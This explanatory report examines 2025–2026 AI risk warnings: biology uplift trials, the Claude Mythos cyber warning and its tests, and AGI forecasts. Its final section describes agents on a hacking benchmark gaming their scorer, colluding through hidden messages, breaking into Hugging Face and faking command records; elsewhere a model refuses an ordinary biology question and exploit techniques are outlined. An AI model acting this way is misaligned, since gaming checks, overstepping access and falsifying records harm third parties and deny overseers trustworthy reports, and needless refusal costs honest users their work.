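In November 2026, a review of the trial's records changed the explanation for its result. Many people had assumed that the models gave good advice but that beginners lacked the practical skill to follow it. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) and colleagues at the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and at RAND tested this assumption by reading participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models.

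They concentrated on the DNA task, which begins with a choice of materials and method that a person can make on a computer. The notebooks suggested that many failures came from this choice rather than from the practical work. Many participants had ordered the right materials along with several wrong ones, and had then used the wrong ones. The original coding counted 56 of the 60 AI users who ordered materials as having ordered the right ones, and because only 12 of those 56 succeeded, the practical work had seemed to be the problem. But only 29 people made their final attempt with a combination and method that could have worked. Counted against those 29, the success rate for the practical part rises from 21% to 41%.

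The models had often given bad advice about this choice. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, said in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. They therefore think a new trial could find more uplift.

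The 41% probably overestimates how well the whole group could have done with correct advice, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work. Even among those 29, 17 failed, so practical skill was still a serious obstacle. SecureBio and RAND were not neutral, since SecureBio had called the barrier of practical skill a myth and RAND had published Brent and McKelvey's argument that safety assessments exaggerate it. But the notebooks record which materials people used, so that part of the finding depends little on opinion. If wrong answers caused many of the failures, the trial is reassuring only about models that make the same mistakes.

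A repeat with current models would be the best test, but no trial of similar size appears to have reported results by early December 2026. The closest recent study is a planning exercise in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) by the AI developer Reflection. Ten novices used the company's Beam model and ten used Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, to plan how to reconstruct a virus, without doing any laboratory work. Reflection concluded that neither model gives beginners material uplift, but the exercise can't support that conclusion because it had no group using only the internet to compare with the two groups using models. The company acknowledged that the sample was small and that one participant's result was far from the others. It has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

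### Stronger results away from the laboratory bench

In the same month that Active Site published its result, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reported a large benefit from many of the same models. Its 57 novices worked only on a computer, for up to 13 hours on the longest tasks. AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%.

The study describes this as being 4.16 times more accurate, and the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) repeats the phrase, but the figure is a ratio of odds. Accuracy rose a little more than threefold, which is still a large effect. The benefit varied with the task. On a programming task, participants with coding experience scored 78% with AI and 17% without. On a virology design task, where the researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, the AI group scored 53% and the internet group 58%. That may mean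 that much of AI's benefit came from finding the right information, although a missing instruction and some refusals by the models also affected that test.

These results are compatible with Active Site's, because a model can greatly improve a beginner's answers in a computer-based test and still not help the same beginner enough to succeed in eight weeks of experiments. The computer-based study does rule out the idea that the models of 2025 offered beginners nothing beyond a web search.

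AI also seems to help trained biologists, at least on written tasks. According to the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the report of safety tests that Anthropic published with the model, biologists with doctorates who had AI scored almost twice as well as those with only the internet on a task about reconstructing a virus. In a trial of 33 people that Anthropic reported with Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, scores averaged 0.64 with AI and 0.37 without. Graders found faults in even the best plans and judged none fully workable. Anthropic ran both tests on its own models, and neither took place in a laboratory.

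Some biosecurity writers conclude that trials of beginners test the wrong people. An expert knows what to ask, recognises a bad answer and may lack only one or two pieces of knowledge, so experts should benefit from a better model well before beginners do. A government that waits for beginners to succeed in a trial would then be warned very late. Past attacks also support this view, since people with graduate degrees ran Aum Shinrikyo's weapons programmes, and investigators concluded that a senior American biodefence researcher had sent the anthrax letters of 2001.

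The reply is that there are far more beginners than experts. If one person in a million would commit mass murder given the means, the United States would have about 300 such people among its 300 million inhabitants but only 0.2 among its 200,000 or so biologists with doctorates. Experts would then be the greater danger only if each were more than 1,500 times as likely to succeed as a beginner. That could easily be true while hardly any beginners can succeed, but it would stop being true if AI made them nearly as likely to succeed as experts. The comparison also assumes that biologists are no more inclined than anyone else to make biological weapons, which is doubtful given the history of such attacks. Active Site's trial tested only beginners, and nobody seems to have run a comparable laboratory trial with experts.

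### Whether the null result slowed the companies

Alarm did not subside after February 2026, which suggests that people did not treat Active Site's result as proof of a false alarm. In May, the Hindustan Times article described biosecurity specialists as more fearful in recent months, and it also reported the trial. It added that the newest models, working alone, scored 55 to 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, up from 43.8% for the best model a year earlier.

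In April, experts whom AI companies had hired to test their chatbots told The New York Times about answers that had alarmed them. According to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026), the Stanford microbiologist David Relman said that one chatbot was "answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it". The companies replied that such answers reflected public information and did not enable real harm. Neither side's case is strong evidence about uplift. Relman can judge whether an answer is clever and dangerous, but his alarm doesn't show that a beginner could use it, and the companies are defending their own products.

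Anthropic tightened its safeguards. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, which it published in September 2026, covers eight months of attempts to misuse its models. Five of the cases were biological. In one, the company's filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research was on making chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily and evade the immune system. Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* adds that the work was linked to a military research institute, although the application described the researchers as civilians. In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude while planning work on bird flu. The filters kept this person from using the strongest models, and Anthropic judged that the weaker ones had given only limited help.

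These people were working scientists, so the trial of beginners is weak evidence of how much AI could help them. Anthropic's explanation for its stricter rules fits the trial quite well. The company's tests had shown that older models such as Claude Opus 4 could not meaningfully help a skilled user with dangerous research, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users*, but newer models could handle much more complex work. The company was therefore arguing that the reassuring evidence about 2025 no longer applied, not that it was wrong.

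Anthropic's own evidence has a different weakness. *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* (McPhillips, 2026) reports that the company found about 35 research efforts that might be concerning in 30 days of activity, but could not be certain whether anyone intended harm. The same experiments can lead to a vaccine or a weapon, so most or even all of these projects could have been legitimate.

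Outsiders could not check the cases because Anthropic withheld the names of the scientists, institutions and countries. The National (2026) quotes a user of X who complained that the company "says more stuff that cannot be verified". The complaint is fair, and Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, notes that Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public that autumn. But the company also disclosed facts that reflect badly on it. When Claude refused questions, the service behind the chikungunya request passed them to more permissive models, and its operator got back into Claude with new identities after a ban. Anthropic says it shared findings with government authorities where appropriate. A public statement from one of those authorities would answer the critics better than more detail from the company.

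The press handled the report more carefully than it had handled GPT-2. McPhillips's headline refers to "possible attempts", and The New York Times titled its article *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (2026). The Times quotes Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense, who wanted only trusted researchers to have access to models this capable in biology.

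Stricter filters burden honest scientists. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a molecular biologist asked several models how a method for preparing patients' samples works. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Four leading models with downloadable weights answered, and the biologist gave the best answers 85%. This was one question, marked by the person who asked it, but it illustrates how a filter on one company's model does little to stop a person who can switch to another. The honest user loses time either way. The case for Anthropic's filters is strongest where its models are clearly better than the alternatives.

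### What governments did, and the reasons they gave

Britain announced an AI Biosecurity Lab in October 2026, eight months after Active Site published its result. The government is providing £100 million. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised up to £200 million more, much of it as credits for using their models. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* reproduces the announcement, which says that increasingly capable AI creates new biological risks and "could lower barriers to harmful activity". *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) quotes the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, on "staying ahead of emerging threats".

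Those reasons are about the future, so a null result about older models does not contradict them. The lab's first projects are meant to detect outbreaks earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments, which would help in a natural epidemic even if AI gave attackers no help at all. The same package gave the AI Security Institute, which tests new models, a funding increase slightly larger than the amount the new lab received.

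The forecasters' estimates suggest that the trial should have had little effect on this decision. If a very large outbreak costs $1 trillion, the expected loss in 2028 is $3 billion at a probability of 0.3% and $2 billion at 0.2%. The government's share of the lab, about $134 million, would pay for itself if it prevented 4.5% of that year's expected loss at the higher probability or 6.7% at the lower. Much of the benefit would go to other countries at either probability. The disagreement among the forecasters matters far more than the trial's effect on their estimates. At 0.005%, the estimate a quarter of the way up their original range, the expected loss is only $50 million, and the lab could not pay for itself in one year by preventing outbreaks of this kind.

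The companies that warn about AI and biology are also partners in the British response. Matt Clifford, who praised the lab on behalf of Anthropic, is a former AI adviser to the prime minister. A sceptic could reasonably say the firms are helping to create demand for their own products. The lab will need access to the best models to do its work, but the firms are providing it free, at least at first.

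The United States set out its policy on synthetic DNA while the trial was still running, so the policy could not take the results into account. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for institutions with federal research funding to order synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences and verify their customers. The plan's stated reason was that AI could create new ways for malicious people to make harmful pathogens.

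Screening is a sensible precaution whichever explanation of the trial is right, because someone with a plan from an AI model or a library still needs the materials, however good the plan is. Active Site gave its participants everything they needed, so its trial could not measure how much of an obstacle obtaining the materials would be.

The United States did weaken its response in other ways. According to SFist, the administration had scaled back some biodefence oversight and funding by April 2026, and important federal posts were vacant. SFist does not link the cuts to the trial, which had come out only two months earlier. They look more like France's treatment of its masks after 2009, when officials still called a pandemic a serious danger while the supplies for dealing with one ran down.

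## Claude Mythos and the cyberattack warning of April 2026

It is much easier to test whether an AI model can break into a computer than whether it can help a beginner make a biological virus. Testers can safely run an attack on a spare machine and soon see whether it works. When Anthropic warned about Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it could therefore offer far more evidence than anyone had for the warnings about biology. But it kept most of that evidence secret, so outsiders had to decide how much of the warning to take on trust.

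### What Anthropic claimed and published

Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos had found thousands of serious software flaws in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser, that the developers did not know about. The company expected such abilities to spread soon, possibly to people who would misuse them, and thought the consequences could be severe. The announcement gave no date or probability for an attack, but Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) had reported on 29 March that Anthropic was privately telling senior US officials that Mythos made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely in 2026.

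Anthropic gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It offered them up to $100 million of free use so they could fix flaws in their software before attackers had a similar model.

Anthropic's technical account, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026), describes how the search worked. The researchers put a program and its source code on an isolated computer and asked Mythos to rank the files by how likely each was to contain a flaw. Separate copies of the model then worked through the files, starting with the most likely. Each copy read the code, guessed where it might fail, and ran the program to check. A final copy filtered out reports that were correct but trivial.

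One of the flaws had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Computers exchange data in numbered pieces, and the receiver reports the range of pieces that have arrived. OpenBSD did not check the lower end of that range. An attacker could enter a number about two billion away from the real one, which made the arithmetic overflow, so the system treated the number as both below one value and above a higher one. It then tried to write to an address that did not exist, and crashed. A thousand runs of the search found this flaw and several dozen others for less than $20,000. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training also asked Mythos for a working attack in the evening and had one by the next morning.

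More than 99% of the flaws were still unrepaired on 7 April, so publishing the details would have helped attackers. Carlini and colleagues admit that this made some of their claims hard to verify. As a partial remedy, they published cryptographic hashes of the unreleased reports. A hash is a short code computed from a document. Changing the document changes the code, and nobody can work back from the code to the document. Anthropic promised to publish each report within 135 days of telling the software's owner about the flaw. Anyone can then recompute the code and confirm that the company already had the same report in April and did not invent the finding afterwards. Until the reports appear, readers cannot tell whether the flaws are real.

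Anthropic had already asked others to trust its account of an AI cyberattack in November 2025, when it reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used AI agents to attack roughly 30 targets worldwide. It said the AI had carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work by itself. Security researchers complained that they could not check the account, which came only from Anthropic.

### The case for doubt

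Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer and now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, made some of the most specific objections. She said Anthropic had not compared Mythos with the automated tools that security teams already use, or published a false-positive rate, which is how often the model reported flaws that did not exist. She also argued that Anthropic made its claims harder for experts to check by withholding the model even from independent evaluators, while presenting the decision as a public service.

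A missing false-positive rate is a serious gap, because a tool that flags every piece of code will find every flaw. An experiment by the security firm AISLE illustrates the problem. Fort, in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, describes taking the code behind some of Anthropic's showcase flaws and giving it to small, cheap models. All eight models he tried found a critical flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. A reader then pointed out that one of them still reported a flaw after the code had been repaired, so Fort gave six models both versions, three times each:

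| Version of the FreeBSD code | Runs | Runs that reported a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 18 | 18 |
| Repaired | 18 | 12 |

If one in every 1,000 sections of a large program had such a flaw, models with these error rates would flag 666 sound sections along with the flawed one. Only one of the six models was right every time. Fort concludes that the system around a model, which chooses the code and checks the results, matters more than the model. AISLE sells such a system, so he has an interest in that conclusion. AISLE's *System Over Model* later reported that a simple version of such a system, using small models, had found the FreeBSD flaw without anyone first picking out the relevant code.

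The small models did less well at turning the FreeBSD flaw into an attack. The attack needed more than 1,000 bytes of instructions, but the flaw left room for only about 304, so Mythos split the instructions across 15 separate requests. None of the small models proposed this, though several suggested other ways round the limit. Fort did not let them run any code, so the comparison probably understates what they could do.

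Anthropic had a better answer on false positives than Khlaaf's objection implies. Most of the flaws it published involve errors in how a program uses memory, and a standard checking tool can confirm these by running the program. Anthropic's contractors also reviewed 198 reports, and their severity ratings matched Mythos's exactly in 89% of them. If those reports were typical, a sample of that size puts the true figure between about 84% and 93%. But Anthropic paid the reviewers and sent them the flaws it thought most serious. The review is therefore good evidence that many of the flaws were real, but weaker evidence about the thousands nobody had yet reviewed.

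The results with small models weaken Anthropic's claim that Mythos was exceptional, and suggest that withholding it would protect people less than Anthropic hoped. But they also make the underlying danger more credible, although they are often cited to show that Anthropic exaggerated. Fortune (2026) observed three days after the announcement that the sceptics' reason for doubt was not reassuring, because anyone can download an open model and use it without supervision.

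Other critics focused on Anthropic's motives. Alex Stamos, who works at a security startup, thought the danger from AI hackers was real but mocked the company's "marketing schtick", comparing its cheerful illustrations to announcing the atomic bomb in a children's cartoon. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) argues that AI companies defend themselves differently from earlier industries, and that cigarette makers cast doubt on unwelcome evidence, whereas AI companies fill public debate with possible future risks. That criticism fits vague warnings about the distant future better than it fits a flaw that OpenBSD's developers confirmed and fixed.

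Anthropic had something to sell, but frightening people may not help an AI company overall, since many of them come to dislike AI. In a passage that Willison (2026) reproduces, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that the public had a negative view of AI but denied that warnings from people like him were the main cause. He blamed a decades-old distrust of companies, governments and the technology industry. Amodei was defending himself and offered no measurements to support his claim. If he is right, though, a more cautious record of warnings would have gained Anthropic little trust in April.

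According to The Star's *Mythos AI alarm bells* (2026), David Sacks, who led President Trump's council of technology advisers, complained that Anthropic had "a history of scare tactics". He still said that the world had no choice but to take the threat seriously.

### What independent testers found

The first independent results appeared six days after the announcement. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gives the 73% success rate on expert tasks mentioned earlier, but those tasks test one skill at a time. A real attack on a company involves many steps, as the attacker moves from one computer to the next. The institute had built a simulated corporate network that an attacker needs 32 steps to take over, and it thought a skilled person would need about 20 hours to do so. It also had a simulated industrial control system called Cooling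 Tower.

In May the institute published results for a newer version of Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* summarises them. Among the earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 had performed best on the corporate network.

| | Claude Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview, April | Mythos Preview, May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete takeovers of the corporate network | None | 3 of 10 attempts | 6 of 10 attempts |
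| Average steps completed, out of 32 | 16 | 22 | Not given |
| Cooling Tower | Not solved | Not solved | 3 of 10 attempts |

With only ten attempts, a model that succeeded three times could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65%, and the rise from three to six could easily be luck. The Cooling Tower result is better evidence that the newer version had improved, since no model had completed that simulation before. In April, Mythos had got stuck on the simulation's ordinary office computers, so its failure then was not evidence that it could not attack industrial equipment.

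The institute concluded from these results that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended systems once it was inside them, but it could not say whether the model would succeed against good defences. It had told Mythos to attack and had given it access to the network. Nobody was defending the network, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the test was like a footballer scoring against the world's worst goalkeeper, though he still called the model a big deal.

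The British institute measured attacks on simulated networks, not the accuracy of bug reports from real software, so its test did not resolve Khlaaf's question about false positives. The security company XBOW came closer to answering it. Its team of ten experts found that Mythos missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when both could read the source code. Mythos also found real flaws in a part of Google's Chromium browser software where earlier models had produced only false positives. XBOW also found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, given more time, often did as well or better for less money.

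GPT-5.5 weakens the idea that Mythos was unique. A leaked draft of Anthropic's announcement had described Mythos as "far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities", but that lead lasted weeks. By May, the AI Security Institute had found that both models substantially exceeded its forecast of how fast cyber capabilities would grow. Anthropic's public announcement had predicted that other models would soon catch up.

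### Who acted, and on what evidence

Several governments responded before anyone outside Anthropic and its partners had published a test.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| By 29 March | Anthropic privately warns US officials |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos, and US officials meet bank chiefs |
| 10 April | The Bank of Canada meets the country's largest banks |
| 13 April | The AI Security Institute publishes its test |
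| 15 April | British ministers write to business leaders |
| The week after | Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, writes to operators of essential services |
| 29 April | Canada's banking regulator emails banks and insurers |

The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the chair of the Federal Reserve, Jerome Powell, called the meeting of 7 April at short notice. They could therefore draw on Anthropic's private briefings, and perhaps their own officials' judgement, but not on published independent evidence. Sullivan & Cromwell, a law firm, thought the meeting undoubtedly reflected Anthropic's discussions with the government. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, wanted banks to know about the risks. He said in Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) that Anthropic would hold back the model "until our officials have figured everything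 out". He was describing a precaution taken before officials had concluded whether the warning was true.

These officials had little reason to help Anthropic with its publicity. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk, and the two were fighting over the label in court. If the administration had believed Anthropic was merely hyping a product, it could have used the announcement against the company. Instead it called in the bankers, which suggests that officials found the private evidence convincing, or at least too worrying to ignore. The meeting also took little effort to arrange, because many of the executives were already in Washington. By the cost-loss rule, even a small chance that the warning was right would have justified it.

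In *AI cyber threats*, the British ministers Kendall and Jarvis (2026) told business leaders that independent testing by the AI Security Institute had found Mythos "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any model it had previously assessed. A week later, Ofcom cited the same evaluation but described the model as "incrementally more capable". Each phrase fits part of the evidence, since the institute had reported continued improvement on separate hacking tasks and a significant improvement on multi-step attacks.

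The ministers also wrote that the abilities of frontier models in this field were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months previously. The institute's estimate from February was 4.7 months. At the ministers' rate, abilities would grow eightfold in a year, rather than about sixfold at the institute's. This was a much smaller simplification than officials made to the swine flu estimates in 1976, and readers could correct it because the institute had published its figure.

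Kendall and Jarvis asked businesses to discuss cyber security at board level, obtain a basic security certificate and sign up for free alerts. They said they recommended the same measures against traditional attacks. A company that thought Mythos was pure marketing would still have had good reason to follow the advice, so compliance would be poor evidence that companies believed the warning.

Canada's banking regulator warned banks in an email that models like Mythos "significantly compress the timeframe for effective risk mitigation", meaning that banks would have less time to repair a flaw before somebody exploited it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Canada’s banking regulator named Claude Mythos in a warning to banks*, quotes the email, which became public under a freedom-of-information law. Both Anthropic's account and the British test were public by 29 April, so the timing does not show which of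 them persuaded the regulator. Parts of the email remain secret, including some of its advice to banks.

Past warnings evidently did not stop American, British or Canadian officials from acting on this one. The record is one-sided, though, because an official who dismissed the warning would have had no reason to call a meeting or write a letter. Martin's alternative explanation for the rush to respond is that organisations rarely lose money by predicting calamity. The same was true of officials who called for full Y2K repairs.

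### The warning by December 2026

Anthropic said in April that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but on 9 June it released a model of the same class to the public. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the company sold one underlying model in two forms. Claude Mythos 5 went to approved users with some safeguards removed. The public version, Fable 5, passes risky questions about hacking or biology to a weaker model, Opus 4.8.

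Critics took the release as proof that the danger had never been serious, but Anthropic had said in April that it hoped to release such models once it could block their most dangerous answers. Anthropic said that it and outside testers had tried to defeat these safeguards before the release. It also continued to report dangerous results. In one test, Mythos took 31 minutes to write an attack on a Windows flaw that was already public, which would leave little time for anyone slow to install updates. Still, the timing gave critics more reason to suspect a commercial motive, because Anthropic had confidentially filed for a sale of shares just over a week before the release, according to Fortune (2026).

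Events since April support the claim that AI can find software flaws on a very large scale. Clubic reported that more than 100,000 flaws had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributed the increase mostly to AI. Attackers had exploited about 1.4% of the flaws, about the same share as before.

Although the share held steady, the number of flaws that attackers used roughly doubled, along with the number recorded. 1.4% of 100,000 is 1,400 flaws, while the same share of the 2025 total would be fewer than 700. The steady share therefore does not by itself show that the warning was a false alarm. But if AI had made it much easier to turn a flaw into an attack, the share should have risen, unless many of the new flaws were too minor to be worth attacking. The figures fit Anthropic's claim about finding flaws better than its claim about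 exploiting them. They are also incomplete, since attackers may yet use flaws discovered only in the autumn.

On 24 November, according to CyberScoop, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the ones it had seen.

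Anthropic's private warning that large-scale attacks would become much more likely in 2026 was therefore at least partly right, though it is hard to say how right because "much more likely" has no number attached. Some security companies had predicted worse. Wendy Whitmore of Palo Alto Networks, one of Anthropic's launch partners, expected "some sort of catastrophic attack" connected with AI agents during the year. The attacks that occurred fell well short of that, and basic precautions could mostly have stopped them. The year's most notorious AI break-in, at Hugging Face in July, was carried out by OpenAI's own agents during a test, not by criminals.

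The British agency's report gives some support to both sides of the argument in April. Attackers were using AI as Anthropic had feared, but many were using the cheap models that Fort had said were good enough. Withholding Mythos could not have prevented those attacks. It may have prevented others, because Anthropic's partners used the head start to look for flaws in their own software. Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's testing team for the project, said the partners had found many thousands of serious flaws within weeks, sometimes twice as many as they would normally find in a year. To show that this prevented attacks, someone would need to find attackers trying to use flaws that the partners had already repaired.

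## Forecasts called wrong in 2025 and the extinction warnings of September 2026

Testers could confirm within weeks that Claude Mythos was good at hacking, but nobody can similarly test the claim that a future AI system will escape human control. People tend to judge such warnings by the track record of those who give them. In August 2025, two White House advisers said that record was bad. In September 2026, a senior researcher at Anthropic put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and President Trump said he had no such concern.

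### The reaction to GPT-5

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had boasted that GPT-5 felt "like a PhD-level expert" in every subject. The model's release in August 2025 was a letdown, according to Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, which introduces its author's interviews for MIT Technology Review. GPT-5 set new records on standard tests, but bugs and OpenAI's quickly reversed decision to shut off its older models overshadowed them.

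David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, wrote that "Doomer narratives were wrong", according to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025). Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reproduces his full post. In it, Sacks said doomers had predicted that the leading model would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and quickly become a godlike superintelligence. Instead, he wrote, the best models had similar scores, companies kept overtaking one another, and each model was developing its own strengths. He added that this could change.

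His colleague Sriram Krishnan, in a statement quoted in *Yes, AI continues to make rapid progress*, called the notion of imminent AGI "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong", without any such reservation. AGI (artificial general intelligence) loosely means AI that can do whatever people can. A critic replied that OpenAI had merely given the name GPT-5 to a cheap, fast model when it had a stronger one in reserve. Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences* also called the name a mistake, and predicted that policymakers would now feel less urgency about preparing for powerful AI, although progress was still rapid.

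The people Sacks and Krishnan were criticising did not think they had been proved wrong. According to Obsolete, the 20 specialists interviewed for MIT Technology Review still thought AGI was possible and very dangerous. Most had moved their expected dates slightly later over the past year, and one, Jeffrey Ladish, said "Thank God we have more time". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said the case for worrying had never depended on AGI being imminent. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, said it would be worth having many people work on the problem even if AGI were 30 years away.

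### Whether the forecasts had failed

Sacks's evidence was true but did little to disprove the theory he was attacking. Under that theory, one model gets far ahead of the others only after AI can do most of the work of AI research. Until then, companies that use similar methods and hire from one another would build similar models whether or not the theory was right. His observation would count against anyone who had expected a single company to be far ahead by mid-2025, but he named nobody who had. Krishnan's claim depends on what "imminent" means. By August, a forecast of AGI by the end of 2025 looked likely to fail, but one for 2027 or 2030 could hardly have been disproved yet.

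In late 2024 an AI safety advocate asked on Twitter for any specific prediction of an AI catastrophe that had proved false. Nobody produced one that met the advocate's standard. The best replies were about proposed rules. One research group had wanted strict controls on models trained with as few as 10²³ computing operations, a level that some publicly released models had already passed. Someone else said a protest group had demanded the deletion of all models above that level, but the advocate could not confirm this.

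Fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, and many followed the advocate because they shared the same worries, so the search could easily have missed some failed predictions. The standard was also strict, because it excluded every call for regulation. Excluding calls to test or license models is reasonable, since someone might support those measures while thinking the danger unlikely. Excluding demands to delete models is less reasonable, because under the cost-loss rule, a person who demands a more burdensome precaution must believe in a greater danger.

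Some prominent warners have made bad forecasts on other subjects. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would be better at the job within five years, or perhaps ten. Five years later, hospitals were still training them. This is a good reason to be wary of Hinton's dates, but that forecast was about jobs. In 2023 he predicted that AI would surpass human intelligence in five to 20 years, and nobody can call that wrong before 2043.

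A fairer test is to score many people's forecasts against the same events. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, did this for the previous 18 months and found that most forecasters had expected too little:

| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
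| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together, at the current rate | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

AI researchers also forecast badly. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them, the median estimate was that AI would not solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Company leaders were among the few who expected too much, and Todd found that what they promised in six months usually took six to 18 months. *AI 2027*, a scenario by the nonprofit AI Futures Project in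 which AI takes over AI research with disastrous results, was one of the most accurate forecasts. Events have moved at 70 to 90% of its pace, so something it placed two years ahead would take 27 to 34 months.

Todd had argued in March 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, so he has an interest in showing that such forecasts were not hype. But he includes his own large errors, such as giving AI only a 7% chance of solving a problem like the one above by the end of 2027. More importantly, test scores and revenue measure how capable and popular AI is, not whether it will turn on people, so someone could have predicted every number in the table and still be wrong about extinction. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected AI to have little effect on employment or the wider economy so far. That small effect may be why many people think AI has fallen short of its promises.

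Marcus reaches the opposite verdict in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*. He approvingly quotes the writer Casey Mock, who said the doomers' predictions had been wrong "nearly without exception". In an essay drafted in 2025, Marcus listed things that language models could not reliably do, such as telling the time or following the rules of chess. He thought it absurd to expect all of these problems to be solved within three years. He is right that a high test score does not amount to AGI, but sceptics' forecasts should be checked too. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted that AI would succeed in mathematics. Todd notes that Marcus called that forecast "pure fantasy".

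The forecasters changed their minds again in 2026. In the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published that November, every author thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed it down. Previously, even the author who expected it soonest had given only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports that the forecasting group Sentinel similarly moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

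The specialists interviewed in 2025 had mostly moved their dates for the danger later, whereas an alarmist would only ever move them earlier. A critic might still say that people who move their dates can never be proved wrong, but the new forecasts are easy to check. The update's forecasters gave AI a 35 to 65% chance of beating top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Suppose a listener puts equal trust in one of these forecasters and in a sceptic who says 10%. If 2028 arrives without such an AI, the listener's trust in the forecaster should fall from 50% to 42% if the forecaster said 35%, and to 28% if the forecaster said 65%.

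### The break-in at Hugging Face

In 2025 Sacks had also found it reassuring that AI models did not set their own objectives and needed constant human direction. OpenAI's agents weakened that argument in July 2026 by attacking another company without being told to.

On 8 July OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a collection of hacking tasks. In each task, an agent has to use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Each agent was supposed to work alone. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. Agents stuck on these looked for ways to cheat, and discovered that they could leave messages for one another in an internal store of software packages. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and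 files in under a week.

The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But their written reasoning shows that they expected the automatic scorer to read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained improperly. So they began to investigate how the scorer worked, which led them to Hugging Face, where they hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs. One agent found working passwords for the site on the open internet. Roughly 700 agents joined the attack, although they acknowledged in their reasoning that it was out of bounds and unethical.

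According to OpenAI's report, summarised in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026), the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's machines and downloaded four private collections of code. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity only on 19 July, then told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July.

Some agents also practised falsifying the record of their own actions. In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, an agent appeared to run one command while actually running another. These were small trials, and in every case the investigators saw, the agents were trying to fool the scorer rather than a person, but people read the same transcripts to find out what an agent has done.

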